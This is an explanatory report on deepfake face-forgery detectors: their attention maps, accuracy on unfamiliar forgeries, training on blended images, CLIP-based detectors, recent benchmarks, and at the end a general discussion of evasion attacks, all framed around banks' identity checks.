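In a made-up example, a three-by-three grid with one channel covers a face with an altered mouth and chin.

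| Row of the grid | F | M | Sigmoid(M) | F′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead and eyes | 4, 2, 6 | −3, −3, −3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Cheeks and nose | 2, 8, 4 | −3, 0, −3 | 0.05, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.1, 4.0, 0.2 |
| Mouth and chin | 6, 10, 8 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 5.7, 9.5, 7.6 |

Evidence of manipulation should be local, because a camera leaves a faint pattern in the fine detail of a photograph and editing software disturbs that pattern only where it changes the picture. The layer raises the bottom row's share of the grid's total from 48% (24 of 50) to 82% (22.8 of 27.7), so the remaining blocks work mainly from the altered part. On a real face, the ideal map is close to 0 everywhere, so almost nothing gets through. Any evidence the map wrongly blanks out is lost to the rest of the network.

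Dang and colleagues tried two ways of producing M. In direct regression, a convolution (a small filter that slides across the grid) calculates each cell's value from the features. The manipulation appearance model allows the network much less freedom:

M = M̄ + A · α

M̄ is the average of 100 masks from FaceApp edits, and A holds the ten patterns that account for most of the variation among those masks, found by principal component analysis. The network estimates only α, the ten weights for mixing the patterns, instead of 361 separate values. This rules out absurd maps, but it also limits every map to the kinds of shapes that FaceApp's filters produce, which may not match the shape of a face swap.

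### Training the map with and without masks

During training, the network tries to reduce a single number, the loss:

L = L_classifier + λ × L_map

L_classifier is the penalty for calling a real face fake or a fake face real. L_map is the penalty for an inaccurate map, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The researchers used λ = 1 to train the map with both penalties and λ = 0 to train it with L_classifier alone, which they call unsupervised training.

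When every image has a mask, training is supervised, and L_map is the sum of the absolute differences between the map and the mask. In the example, the mask has ones in the bottom row and zeros elsewhere. The map differs from the mask by 0.05 in eight cells and by 0.5 in the centre cell, so the loss is 0.90.

Often nobody has the original of a fake, so no mask exists. For this case the researchers designed a weakly supervised loss that needs only the label. On a real face it pushes every value towards 0. On a fake, it is

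|max(Sigmoid(M)) − 0.75|

so it asks only that the highest value anywhere on the map be about 0.75. The example map, with a maximum of 0.95, gets a loss of 0.20. A map with 0.75 at one cell on the forehead and 0 everywhere else gets a loss of exactly 0, although it misses the mouth completely and blanks out the evidence there. With a mask, the same map would have a loss of 3.75. Only the classifier's penalty works against such a map, and it does so indirectly.

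### What the map added

The table shows results for XceptionNet with the extra layer between the fourth and fifth of the eight blocks in the network's middle part. "Pixels right" is the share of pixels where the map matches the mask.

| Version of XceptionNet | AUC | TDR at 0.1% FDR | TDR at 0.01% FDR | Pixels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra layer | 99.61 | 85.26 | 77.42 | – |
| Regression, unsupervised | 99.76 | 89.70 | 77.07 | 12.89 |
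| Regression, weakly supervised | 99.66 | 75.20 | 46.57 | 30.99 |
| Regression, supervised | 99.64 | 90.78 | 83.83 | 88.44 |
| Appearance model, unsupervised | 99.55 | 77.95 | 58.55 | 36.66 |
| Appearance model, weakly supervised | 99.68 | 82.74 | 72.47 | 69.49 |
| Appearance model, supervised | 99.26 | 86.43 | 77.72 | 85.93 |

Dang and colleagues' main measure is the detection rate at a 0.01% false-alarm rate. Supervised regression raises this rate from 77.42% for plain XceptionNet to 83.83%, while the AUC rises only from 99.61% to 99.64%. Regression with weak supervision lowers the plain network's detection rate to 46.57%, probably because the weak loss lets the network shrink its map to one cell. The appearance model can't do this, and its detection rate falls much less under the same loss.

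The result for the unsupervised regression map is harder to explain. The map differs from the masks on 87% of pixels, yet it raises the detection rate at a 0.1% false-alarm rate from 85.26% to 89.70%, about four-fifths of the gain from full supervision, which reaches 90.78%. If the layer helped by directing the network to the altered area, a map this wrong should not have helped. Perhaps the network benefits from being able to strengthen or weaken cells regardless of their location, or perhaps part of the gain is chance.

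VGG16, an older and weaker network, improved by more than chance can easily explain. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, its detection rate rose from 51.14% to 61.97% with regression and to 87.25% with the appearance model. The researchers suggest that VGG16 has too little capacity to produce a free-form map and classify at the same time, so it gains more from the appearance model's ready-made patterns.

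### A threshold that rests on three photographs

At a 0.01% false-alarm rate, the detector can flag only two or three real test images, so the detection rates depend on those few images. The researchers also trained the supervised regression version with the layer after each of the eight blocks, and the results show how unstable the measure is.

| Layer after block | AUC | TDR at 0.1% FDR | TDR at 0.01% FDR |
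|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.82 | 92.80 | 71.46 |
| 2 | 99.84 | 90.14 | 67.95 |
| 3 | 99.50 | 72.50 | 49.06 |
| 4 | 99.64 | 90.78 | 83.83 |
| 5 | 99.49 | 89.03 | 82.70 |
| 6 | 99.72 | 86.02 | 63.08 |
| 7 | 99.78 | 88.98 | 28.51 |
| 8 | 98.62 | 79.95 | 74.24 |

At 0.01%, the last three positions give 63%, 29% and 74%, and it is hard to see why moving the layer by one block should matter so much. Only two of the eight positions beat the plain network's 77.42%. Dang and colleagues present the highest-scoring of the eight as their best version, and if they chose it using these same test results, its figure is biased upward as well as unstable.

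If the real images were independent, a threshold that wrongly flags two of the 25,505 could have an actual false-alarm rate from about 0.002% to 0.03%. For a threshold that flags 25, a nominal 0.1%, the range is about 0.07% to 0.14%. Estimating a 0.01% rate with the same relative precision would take about 250,000 real images. But the images are not independent, because the 18,754 real video frames in the subset come from at most 1,000 videos, and a face that is difficult in one frame is usually difficult in the next.

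The 0.1% column is therefore the better evidence. In that column, six of the eight positions beat the plain network's 85.26% by one to eight points, and the other two fall well short. The layer probably helps XceptionNet a little, but the six-point gain in the headline comparison is too small to count as established.

More images of the same kind would not show a bank how often the detector would flag its genuine applicants. The real faces are web portraits and frames from YouTube, not selfies taken in dim rooms and compressed by a bank's app. The real test images that the detector most confidently called fake included low-quality pictures and faces with heavy make-up, and honest applicants submit both. A threshold that flags one web portrait in 1,000 might flag a much larger share of selfies, so a service would have to set its own threshold using images from its genuine applicants.

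### Face swaps were the hardest to catch

The overall rates also mix easy fakes with difficult ones. Dang and colleagues broke down their best version's results by type of manipulation.

| Kind of fake | AUC | TDR at 0.1% FDR | TDR at 0.01% FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity swap | 99.43 | 77.76 | 65.16 |
| Expression swap | 99.40 | 80.87 | 71.23 |
| Attribute editing | 99.92 | 90.93 | 81.32 |
| Fully synthetic | 100.00 | 99.96 | 99.89 |

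The detector caught nearly every fully synthetic face, which the researchers attributed to a distinctive trace that GANs leave across the whole image. It did worst on identity and expression swaps, the two kinds that let a fraudster pass as the victim of a stolen document. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, it missed more than one in five identity swaps, even though all of them were made with methods it had trained on. For a bank worried about face swaps, that figure is more relevant than the overall 90.78%.

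The breakdown doesn't quite match the published overall rates of 90.78% at 0.1% and 83.83% at 0.01%. Weighted by the number of test images, the four rates average about 88% and 80%. The researchers may have used a different set of real images or another training run for the breakdown. The order of the four kinds is probably right, since it is the same on nearly every measure.

### People against the detector

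To see how well people would do, Dang and colleagues showed ten participants 110 images, ten from each of the dataset's 11 sources. Of these, 30 were real and 80 were fake. The participants labelled each image as real, entirely fake or partly fake, and outlined the altered parts of the partly fake ones.

The participants correctly judged whether an image was real or fake 68.18% of the time, while the detector was right 97.27% of the time (107 of 110 images). Calling every image fake would have scored 72.7%, but the participants' AUC of 81.71% suggests they could tell real from fake to some extent. According to the researchers, people relied on image quality, large flaws and odd lighting, and missed the fine traces that the network detects.

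The study also reports detection rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 0.01%. At both, the detection rate is 42.50% for people and 85.00% for the detector. The results are identical because the test used only 30 real images, so a single false alarm is a rate of 3.3% and neither limit allows any. A detector that flags none of the 30 could still flag up to about one genuine face in ten in wider use.

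The results also don't carry over directly to a bank's reviewers, who see the whole application and can notice a selfie that doesn't match the document, as one reportedly did in the ABN AMRO case.

### How well the maps match the edits

The share of pixels on which a map matches the mask can be misleading. If an edit covers one-ninth of the picture, a blank map matches the mask on about 89% of the pixels. A common alternative is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both the map and the mask mark, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. But IoU is 0 for every map that misses the edit entirely, whether it marks nothing or the wrong half of the face, and it is undefined for a real face with a blank map, because both areas are zero.

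Dang and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, inverse intersection non-containment (IINC), for which lower is better:

IINC = 1 / (3 − |U|) × (2 − |I| / |P| − |I| / |G|)

P is the predicted area, G the area of the true mask, I their intersection and U their union. U must be expressed as a share of the whole picture for the formula to work. The two fractions are the share of the marked area that is altered and the share of the altered area that the map marks. The second bracket counts as 0 if P and G are both zero, and as 1 if only one of them is.

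In the three-by-three example, the true mask is the bottom row. If every cell above 0.1 counts as marked, the predicted area is the bottom row plus the centre cell. The intersection has three cells and the union has four, so IINC = (2 − 3/4 − 3/3) / (3 − 4/9) = 0.10. The table compares this map with two bad maps.

| Cells the map marks | Pixels right | IoU | IINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row and centre | 89% | 0.75 | 0.10 |
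| None | 67% | 0 | 0.38 |
| Top row | 33% | 0 | 0.86 |

The detector's maps were almost always blank on real faces, with an IINC of 0.015. The IoU was 0.847 on fully synthetic faces, where the detector should mark everything, but only 0.401 on partly altered faces. If the marked and altered areas were the same size, that would mean 57% of each overlapped the other. A reviewer could use such a map to find roughly which part of the face to examine, but should not rely on its outline.

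Diffusion models have since made the outlines of edited regions harder to find. In *DiffFace-Edit*, Ding, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested eight programs that mark edited regions, using faces partly altered by diffusion models. The best program's average IoU was 0.91 when the rest of each picture was untouched, but 0.03 when the generator had also left faint changes across the whole picture. A mask with a threshold of 0.1 would label most of those faint changes as authentic, so training on such masks probably wouldn't help.

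### Later tests of the idea

Chen and Yang (2020), in *Attentive Semantic Exploring for Manipulated Face Detection*, rebuilt the attention layer and added it to XceptionNet while testing their own detector. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points on four datasets, but fell from 97.12% to 96.65% on a merged set of all four, which covered 11 manipulation methods. Of the five sets, the merged one is closest to the mixture in DFFD, so the drop is evidence against the layer, though half a point is a small difference.

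*DeepfakeBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) retrained 15 detectors under identical conditions. On the kind of fakes used in training, XceptionNet had an AUC of 96.24% with the layer and 96.37% without it. Yan and colleagues suspect that many published gains come from differences in pre-training and in how researchers vary the training images, not from the new methods. Neither re-test compared detection rates at very low false-alarm rates, where Dang and colleagues found their gain, so the gain remains unconfirmed but not refuted.

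Detectors that mark the altered area are still common. *MFVLR* (2026) uses a separate part of the network to predict a full-size mask of the area. *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026) describes rough masks that the team derived from written explanations of what is wrong with each fake. These masks provide weak supervision for images that come without an original.

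The closest successor is the detector in *RLDF* (Reddy and Das, 2026), built for faces in which only a part, such as the eyes or mouth, has been swapped. It divides the image into 256 patches, estimates how likely each is to be forged, and gives suspicious patches more weight. It learns these estimates from real-or-fake labels alone. Its loss pushes up all the patch scores of a fake, whereas the weak loss of 2020 required only one high value. Reddy and Das found that the map of patch scores collapses without the terms that push scores up on fakes and down on real images.

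Reddy and Das then removed the map's influence. Accuracy on older benchmarks of fully swapped faces barely changed (77.1% with the map, 77.2% without it). On partly swapped faces it fell from 76.1% to 60.7%, which they take as proof that a detector has to locate small forgeries to catch them. But the AUC on the same partly swapped faces fell only from 86.1% to 85.0%, so the detector still ranked fakes above real faces almost as well without the map. A bank that sets its own threshold could therefore recover much of the lost accuracy.

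## Keeping a detector accurate on forgeries it has not seen

Dang and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 99.64% on test images from its own collection, but only 64.4% on Celeb-DF, a set of face-swapped celebrity videos it had not trained on. Since chance is 50%, it lost about 70% of its advantage over guessing. A cross-dataset test is closer to a bank's situation than a test on familiar forgeries, because the bank doesn't know which generator a fraudster will use.

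The researchers then added UADFV, an older collection of 49 real and 49 fake videos, to the training data. The table gives AUCs on Celeb-DF for XceptionNet with and without the extra layer that marks altered areas.

| Training data | XceptionNet | With the extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| UADFV | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| DFFD (their own collection) | 63.9 | 64.4 |
| Both | 67.6 | 71.2 |

Training on both collections instead of UADFV alone added 14 to 15 points, while the layer added between 0.5 and 5. The variety of the training data therefore mattered more than the design of the network. Even the best version rated the real face more suspicious than the fake in almost three out of ten pairs.

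### What a detector learns from its training data

During training, a network adjusts its weights until its scores separate the real images from the fakes. It can use any consistent difference between them, and the easiest to learn is often a trace of a particular generator, such as the regular fine pattern that appears when the generator enlarges a small internal grid into a full picture. Once the network separates the training images almost perfectly, the loss is close to zero, and further training does not teach it other signs of forgery. A forgery from a different generator lacks that trace, so the network scores it as real.

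*Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019), by researchers at Peking University and Microsoft, shows a detector performing worse on forgeries it has not seen. The researchers trained XceptionNet on fakes from one of the four methods in FaceForensics++ and measured its AUC on all four. DeepFakes and FaceSwap swap identities, while Face2Face and NeuralTextures swap expressions.

| Trained on | DeepFakes | Face2Face | FaceSwap | NeuralTextures |
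|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 99.38 | 75.05 | 49.13 | 80.39 |
| Face2Face | 87.56 | 99.53 | 65.23 | 65.90 |
| FaceSwap | 70.12 | 61.70 | 99.36 | 68.71 |
| NeuralTextures | 93.09 | 84.82 | 47.98 | 99.50 |

All four methods altered the same 1,000 source videos, so differences in cameras or filming conditions can't explain the drops. The kind of manipulation also poorly predicts which unseen forgeries a detector will catch. The detector trained on DeepFakes did no better than chance on FaceSwap, the other identity swap, but reached 80% on NeuralTextures, which does not swap identities. A supplier's statement that its detector "covers face swaps" is therefore of little use unless it names the generators.

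Changing the dataset makes the problem worse. XceptionNet trained on all four methods had an AUC of 87.86% on a collection released by Google, 48.98% on the preview set of the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), a public competition, and 36.19% on Celeb-DF. An AUC well below 50%, as on Celeb-DF, means that the detector usually ranked a real video as more suspicious than a fake one, so it had learned a difference between real and fake videos that was reversed in the new collection.

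Compression weakens the evidence further. The AUC of the same researchers' detector fell from 98.52% on uncompressed FaceForensics++ videos to 87.35% after light compression and 61.6% after heavy compression. Bank apps also compress the video they send, which removes some of the evidence.

Detectors can also learn differences that have nothing to do with forgery. If the real videos in a training set come from news broadcasts and the fakes from a studio, a network can separate them by the background. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 training sets that included the original video for every fake and 20 sets of the same size that included none of the originals. Detectors trained without the originals fitted the training data faster and did worse on validation videos from other collections. When the original is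 included, the person and the background are the same in both videos, so the network has to find traces of the alteration.

Some test collections are also easy for reasons unrelated to forensics. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) proposes checking for this by fitting a linear classifier to the features of a general-purpose model not trained to detect forgeries. Yermakov and colleagues report a similar experiment in which such a classifier, trained on FaceForensics++, had an AUC of 94.6% on UADFV but 57.8% on DeepSpeak v2, a 2025 collection. A high score on UADFV is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognise forgery.

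### Training on artificial blends

Most older face-manipulation methods find the face, generate a new one and blend it into the original picture. The generated face looks different from one method to the next, but blending joins two images with different noise, compression and colour statistics, and the join is detectable. Face X-ray trains a network to find that join.

The method describes a forged image as a mixture of two pictures:

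I = M ⊙ F + (1 − M) ⊙ B

A face swap blends a new face into a background picture using a mask M, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The "face X-ray" is 4 × M × (1 − M) at each pixel. If the mask rises from the hair to the cheek through the values 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1, the X-ray is 0, 0.36, 1, 0.36 and 0, which appears as a bright line along the join. A real photograph has no join, so its X-ray is blank.

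Training this way needs no deepfakes. For each real face, the software randomly picks one of the 100 other real faces whose eyes, nose, mouth and jaw are in the most similar positions, matches its average colour and blends it in through a randomly shaped mask. The network learns to predict the X-ray and use it to classify the image.

Most of the gain on the four methods in FaceForensics++ came from the training images. A network trained as an ordinary classifier on fakes from a single method had an average AUC across the four of between 69.5% and 86.0%. The same network reached 94.5% when trained on blends, and 98.5% when it was also trained to draw the X-ray.

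On unfamiliar collections the method did much better than XceptionNet, though still not well enough for a bank.

| Detector and training data | Google's collection | DFDC preview | Celeb-DF |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, FaceForensics++ fakes | 87.86 | 48.98 | 36.19 |
| Face X-ray, blends only | 93.47 | 71.15 | 74.76 |
| Face X-ray, blends and fakes | 95.40 | 80.92 | 80.58 |

Blends of two people's faces sometimes have obvious flaws, which a network can learn to spot. In *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022) instead blend a photograph with itself. They make two copies of one real photograph, slightly change the colour or sharpness of one copy, resize and shift the copy that supplies the face, and blend the two through a randomly deformed mask. The result shows the same person in the same pose, with only faint inconsistencies at the edge of the blend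 and in the colour and fine detail. To detect these, a network has to rely on subtle evidence that many forgeries share.

Trained on real videos from FaceForensics++ and their self-blended versions, the detector had an AUC of 93.18% on the second version of Celeb-DF, 86.15% on the DFDC preview and 72.42% on the larger DFDC test set. When Shiohara and Yamasaki trained the same network on blends of two people, its AUC on Celeb-DF was 69.40%. Both kinds of blend gave about 97.5% on Google's collection, and two-person blends did slightly better on FFIW, a set of videos that often show several people (85.69% against 84.83%).

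Turning off single steps also had different effects on different collections, which a single average over them hides. Without the changes to colour and sharpness, the AUC fell to 70.68% on Celeb-DF but rose to 88.31% on FFIW. Each collection contains the traces of its own generators, and a recipe that imitates one set of traces well may not imitate another.

The detector did better on a collection when its real training videos came from that collection, even though it had never seen a deepfake. The AUC rose by 2.6 points on the DFDC preview and by 3.2 points on FFIW. A bank has many genuine selfies and few confirmed fakes, so it could train on its own customers' images if the law and its terms of service allow it. It would have to remove known fraud cases first, because any fake left among the "real" images would train the network to accept similar ones.

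A detector that looks for joins finds little when a generator has made the whole picture. Shiohara and Yamasaki's detector had an AUC of only 69.11% on fully synthetic faces from StyleGAN. Dang and colleagues' detector, which had trained on StyleGAN images, caught almost all fakes of this kind. The two detectors fail on different attacks, so a service that expects both needs both kinds of training.

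Newer face swaps also leave less of a join between the face and the background. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, found that detection accuracy was 93.7% for a swap method that generates only the face area, and 81.8% and 79.3% for two that regenerate the face and background together. The comparison covers only a few methods, but it fits the explanation that much of the evidence of a swap is at the join.

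### Varying the features instead of the pictures

Latent space data augmentation (LSDA), a 2024 method, adds variety later, in the features that the network extracts. Amada and colleagues, who used it as a baseline, describe it as augmenting forgery features so that the network doesn't overfit to the artifacts of particular methods. As a made-up example with two features per image, suppose fakes from one generator lie near (4, 0) and fakes from another near (0, 4). Mixing them equally gives a point near (2, 2), which belongs to neither generator, and stretching or shifting the points gives more examples. The network then has to treat a whole region as fake instead of two small clusters.

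LSDA's published AUCs are 91.1% on Celeb-DF and 77.0% on DFDC, against 93.2% and 72.4% for self-blended images, so neither method is clearly better. LSDA's mixing can fill the space between known forgeries and a little beyond it, but a new generator that leaves an unrelated trace may produce features far from all of them.

### Starting from a large pretrained model

Since about 2024, many of the leading methods have started from a large vision model trained for other purposes, usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP's training images are far more varied than those in any deepfake collection, so its features are less likely to depend on one camera, place or type of video.

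It is difficult to train CLIP to detect forgeries without destroying what it learned in pretraining. When Yermakov and colleagues retrained all the weights of their pretrained models, the detectors quickly overfitted. They then tried LoRA, which limits retraining to a small correction of each weight matrix, at its smallest size. After two passes through the data, that version separated the training images almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.99%), but its results on the validation videos did not improve.

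Recent methods therefore keep most of the pretrained model frozen. Forensics Adapter (2025) runs a small second network alongside CLIP and trains it to find blending boundaries, which combines CLIP with the idea behind Face X-ray. Effort (2025) splits the model's weights mathematically into a main part, which it freezes, and a remainder, which it trains on forgeries. According to *Spatiotemporal Message Flow Adapter for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026), DFD-FCG (2025) adds a decoder that examines four facial regions and follows small patches from frame to frame. In *Generalizable Face Forgery Detection via Separable Prompt Learning*, Yang, Wu and Li (2026) instead train two prompts for CLIP's text encoder to draw out what CLIP already encodes about forgery.

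GenD, Yermakov and colleagues' own detector, makes the smallest change. It trains only the layer normalization parameters, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, plus a final linear classifier. Together these are 0.03% of about 304 million parameters, or roughly 90,000. The loss has three terms:

L = L_classifier + 0.1 × L_align + 0.5 × L_uniform

Before calculating the last two, the software scales every feature vector to length 1, so they all lie on the surface of a sphere. L_align is the average squared distance between vectors of the same class, so minimising it pulls real faces towards other real faces and fakes towards other fakes. L_uniform is the logarithm of the average of e^(−2d²), where d is the distance between two vectors. Two identical vectors contribute 1 to that average and two at right angles about 0.02, so minimising this term spreads the vectors over the sphere.

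Yermakov and colleagues trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on 14 other datasets released between 2019 and 2025. They used the published weights for the two competing detectors. The table shows AUCs for GenD with CLIP and with two pretrained models from Meta, PE and DINOv3.

| Detector | Mean of 14 sets | DeepSpeak v2 (2025) | Celeb-DF++ (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics Adapter | 88.4 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
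| Effort | 88.5 | 64.4 | 78.7 |
| GenD (CLIP) | 91.2 | 77.7 | 85.9 |
| GenD (PE) | 91.4 | 78.6 | 89.5 |
| GenD (DINOv3) | 91.6 | 79.4 | 83.5 |

The lead of about three points probably overstates GenD's advantage. The researchers chose its settings using validation videos from four of the collections, including DeepSpeak v2 and Celeb-DF++. They used no test videos for this, but the settings still suit those collections. On the other ten collections, GenD averages 93.0% to 94.0%, compared with 92.2% for Effort and 91.7% for Forensics Adapter, a lead of one or two points.

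Using a pretrained model at all brings a larger and better supported gain. On DFDC, self-blended images gave 72.4%, while Forensics Adapter and GenD with CLIP both gave about 87%. Tuning also matters. A linear classifier on top of a frozen CLIP averaged only 76.0% over the 14 sets, and adjusting the normalization parameters raised that to 90.3%.

Yermakov and colleagues also compared training collections of different ages. A detector trained on DeepSpeak v2 did well on that collection but poorly on older ones, while one trained on FaceForensics++, from 2019, often did as well or better on recent collections. FaceForensics++ mixes four quite different forgery methods, and that variety may matter more than its age. A bank that replaces its old training fakes with new ones could therefore lose protection against older tools, which are still in use, so it should add the new fakes to the old.

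### Results on newer forgeries and on fakes from the internet

Most of the collections so far contain fakes that researchers made with a few generators. DF40, from 2024, widened the range to 40 methods, covering face swaps, expression swaps and diffusion-made faces. Later benchmarks either collect fakes that people circulated or use the newest generators.

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) took the first route in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that social media users or visitors to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service, had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The material came from 88 websites in 52 languages. Seven people labelled it by tracing the original sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and discarded anything they couldn't classify.

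| Open-source detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| UFD (images) | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE (images) | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR (images) | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video and 45% for images. The figure for images matches the table, but the average fall for video calculated from the table is about 41%. The difference hardly matters, since five of the six detectors scored within six points of chance.

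Commercial products did better than open-source models. The best of eight commercial image detectors had an AUC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 82%. It caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of what it flagged was fake. The best of six commercial video detectors had an AUC of 0.79. None of the 22 commercial models tested, including those for audio, reached 90% accuracy. Part of the commercial advantage seems to come from training data. After training on 60% of the new collection, the open-source GenConViT reached an AUC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 75% on the rest, compared with 78% accuracy for the best commercial video model.

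The same detectors would probably do better than these figures on a random sample of internet videos, because people tended to submit material they found hard to judge. The task also differs from a bank's selfie check, which receives one face, close to the camera. The collection includes political speeches, crowds and videos in which only some faces are fake.

Yang and colleagues' 2026 collection, DeepFake-MIX, combines fakes from 26 methods with over 5,000 clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. All eight detectors they tested did worse on the social media clips than on their usual benchmarks. The largest drop was from 99% accuracy to 69%. Some of the lost accuracy could be due to a badly placed threshold.

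The retouching tests apply directly to selfies, because many phones smooth and brighten faces automatically. Without retouching, a detector based on ResNet50, a common image network, flagged 27.1% of real images as fake and missed 21.7% of fakes. With heavy skin smoothing, it flagged 39.3% of real images, and with heavy brightening, it missed 35.0% of fakes. A bank should therefore include retouched genuine selfies when it measures how often it rejects genuine users.

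*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test on the newest video generators. A language model described each of 271 real clips of one person speaking, and seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 used the descriptions to produce 2,420 matching fakes. Three open-source generators also made versions that start from the real clip's first frame. All nine detectors tested had been trained on FaceForensics++. The table gives AUCs for five of them.

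| Detector | Celeb-DF++ | DF26 |
|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | 94.3 | 49.8 |
| PwTF-DVD | 92.3 | 63.1 |
| GenD (PE) | 89.9 | 69.7 |
| Effort | 78.7 | 44.0 |
| Forensics Adapter | 75.6 | 56.6 |

The best detector on Celeb-DF++ did no better than chance on the newer test, so rankings on Celeb-DF++ don't predict rankings on new generators. On videos from the commercial generator Grok Imagine 1.0, eight of the nine detectors had AUCs below 50%. Effort's was 13.6%, which means it rated the real video as more suspicious than the fake in 86% of pairs of real and fake videos.

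Shykula and colleagues then retrained GenD (PE) on a small part of the new material, the clips of people making official statements, and tested it on the other two kinds of scene. The category has 71 real clips, so each retrained version saw at most about 71 fakes, all from one open-source generator. Training on HunyuanVideo 1.5 raised the AUC from 66.5% to 96.8% on Grok Imagine and from 76.6% to 95.6% on Google's Veo 3.1, though the detector had seen no video from either. On Kling 3.0 the AUC stayed at about 70%. The average over all generators rose from 76.0% to 82.3% with HunyuanVideo, barely changed with Wan 2.2 and fell to 72.3% with LTX 2.3. New training data can therefore restore much of the lost accuracy, but it is hard to tell in advance which data will do so.

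The study also tested people, who recognised 76.0% of the real videos and 52.6% of the fakes across 232 sessions. They did worst on LTX 2.3 videos that start from a real frame, calling only 25.2% of them fake. They also called 24.0% of the real videos fake, so they evidently could not tell the two apart. Three of the detectors had AUCs of about 80% to 84% on these LTX 2.3 videos. People recognised 76.5% of the Grok Imagine videos, on which most detectors did worse than chance. A manual reviewer and a detector can therefore catch each other's misses, at least on this kind of material.

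Even the better AUCs are less reassuring for a bank than they look. If the scores of real and fake images follow two bell curves of equal width, the AUC determines the share of fakes caught at each false-alarm rate.

| AUC | Fakes caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 99% | 83% |
| 96% | 56% |
| 91.6% | 35% |
| 69.7% | 5% |

Real scores rarely follow bell curves exactly, and the detectors that Dang and colleagues compared show how far the extremes can differ. Still, assuming they do gives an equal error rate of 35.8% for GenD (PE) on DF26, close to the measured 35.9%. If the assumption holds roughly elsewhere, a detector with GenD's average AUC on unfamiliar collections would miss about two-thirds of fakes at a threshold that stops one honest applicant in 100.

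### Deliberate evasion

None of the forgers in these tests tried to get past a particular detector. An attacker can alter a finished fake so that the detector scores it as real. A detector typically takes in about 150,000 pixel values, and many changes that are each too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid demonstrated such attacks on detectors of generated images in 2020, including a case where the attacker had no access to the detector. The Face X-ray researchers had acknowledged in 2019 that someone could create such images to fool their method.

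*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark by the verification company Sumsub in which simple changes in image quality defeated most open-source detectors. Blur and strong compression remove the fine detail that reveals a forgery. A fraudster can add them deliberately, but they can also come from an honest applicant's old phone, so a service can't reject every poor image. It can ask the applicant for a better one.

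Developers usually make a detector more robust by adding altered images to its training data, which helps moderately against ordinary disturbances. When Yang and colleagues added random text, stickers and other overlays to their training images, accuracy on real-world clips rose by about 5%. Amada and colleagues reduced the effect of blur with a detector that uses a stronger face recognition network and the reference photograph. Its AUC fell 25 to 30 points less under blur than those of two rival detectors, but it was less accurate than both on undamaged images from a dataset it was not trained on.

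Adversarial training can make a detector more resistant to changes designed to fool it. The software searches for a damaging change to each training image and then trains on the result, which multiplies the computing time. The protection extends mainly to changes of the size and type used in training, and accuracy on ordinary images often falls. Published results rarely show whether the protection justifies these drawbacks. Yermakov and colleagues, for example, tested GenD against blur, compression and resizing but not against targeted attacks.

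### The argument that generators always win

The results on new generators seem to support a common argument that detection is bound to fail in the long run. It has four premises:

1. Any difference that lets a detector recognise fakes can also be used to train a better generator.
2. Generators keep improving, so the differences will shrink to nothing.
3. The attacker moves last and can adjust a fake until the detector accepts it.
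4. The attacker needs only one success, while the detector has to stop every attempt.

A GAN's generator improves by learning to fool its discriminator. But companies that develop video generators mainly want their output to look good to people, so they have little reason to remove traces that only software can find. In the DF26 study, the LTX 2.3 videos fooled nearly everyone but still gave some detectors usable evidence. Most fraudsters use ready-made tools rather than train their own generators. But a skilled supplier could train a generator against public detectors and sell it, so a bank that relies on a well-known open-source detector is more exposed than one whose detector outsiders can't obtain.

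The evidence is mixed on whether the differences between fakes and camera images are shrinking to nothing. Yermakov and colleagues found no steady rise in difficulty across test sets from 2019 to 2025, but DF26 was much harder for the same detectors. Even so, a few dozen new training clips brought the AUC above 93% on three of the four commercial generators, so those generators left detectable traces that the older training data had not covered. In theory, no detector could beat chance on fakes with exactly the same statistics as camera images. Generators in early 2026 had not reached that limit, and nobody knows when or whether they will.

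The assumption that forgers can adapt to a detector after it is built is strongest on the open internet, where they can revise a video for weeks and test it against public detectors. Identity verification limits their ability to do this in three ways.

An impersonator gets few tries before the bank blocks the identity. Blocking does little against an attacker with many stolen documents, who gets more tries with each one, unless the bank links the applications by device or face.

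The attacker also doesn't see the detector's score. With a score, he could see whether each small change helped, but an answer of "accepted" or "rejected" gives him at most one bit per attempt. Three attempts can distinguish at most eight possibilities, and a rejection might be due to the document or the device rather than the face. He can get around this by practising on a different detector at home. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes how changes made to fool a substitute model can also fool a system the attacker can't inspect. Its examples are trading and fraud-detection models, so they don't show how often this works against a bank's face check, but Carlini and Farid's result suggests that it can.

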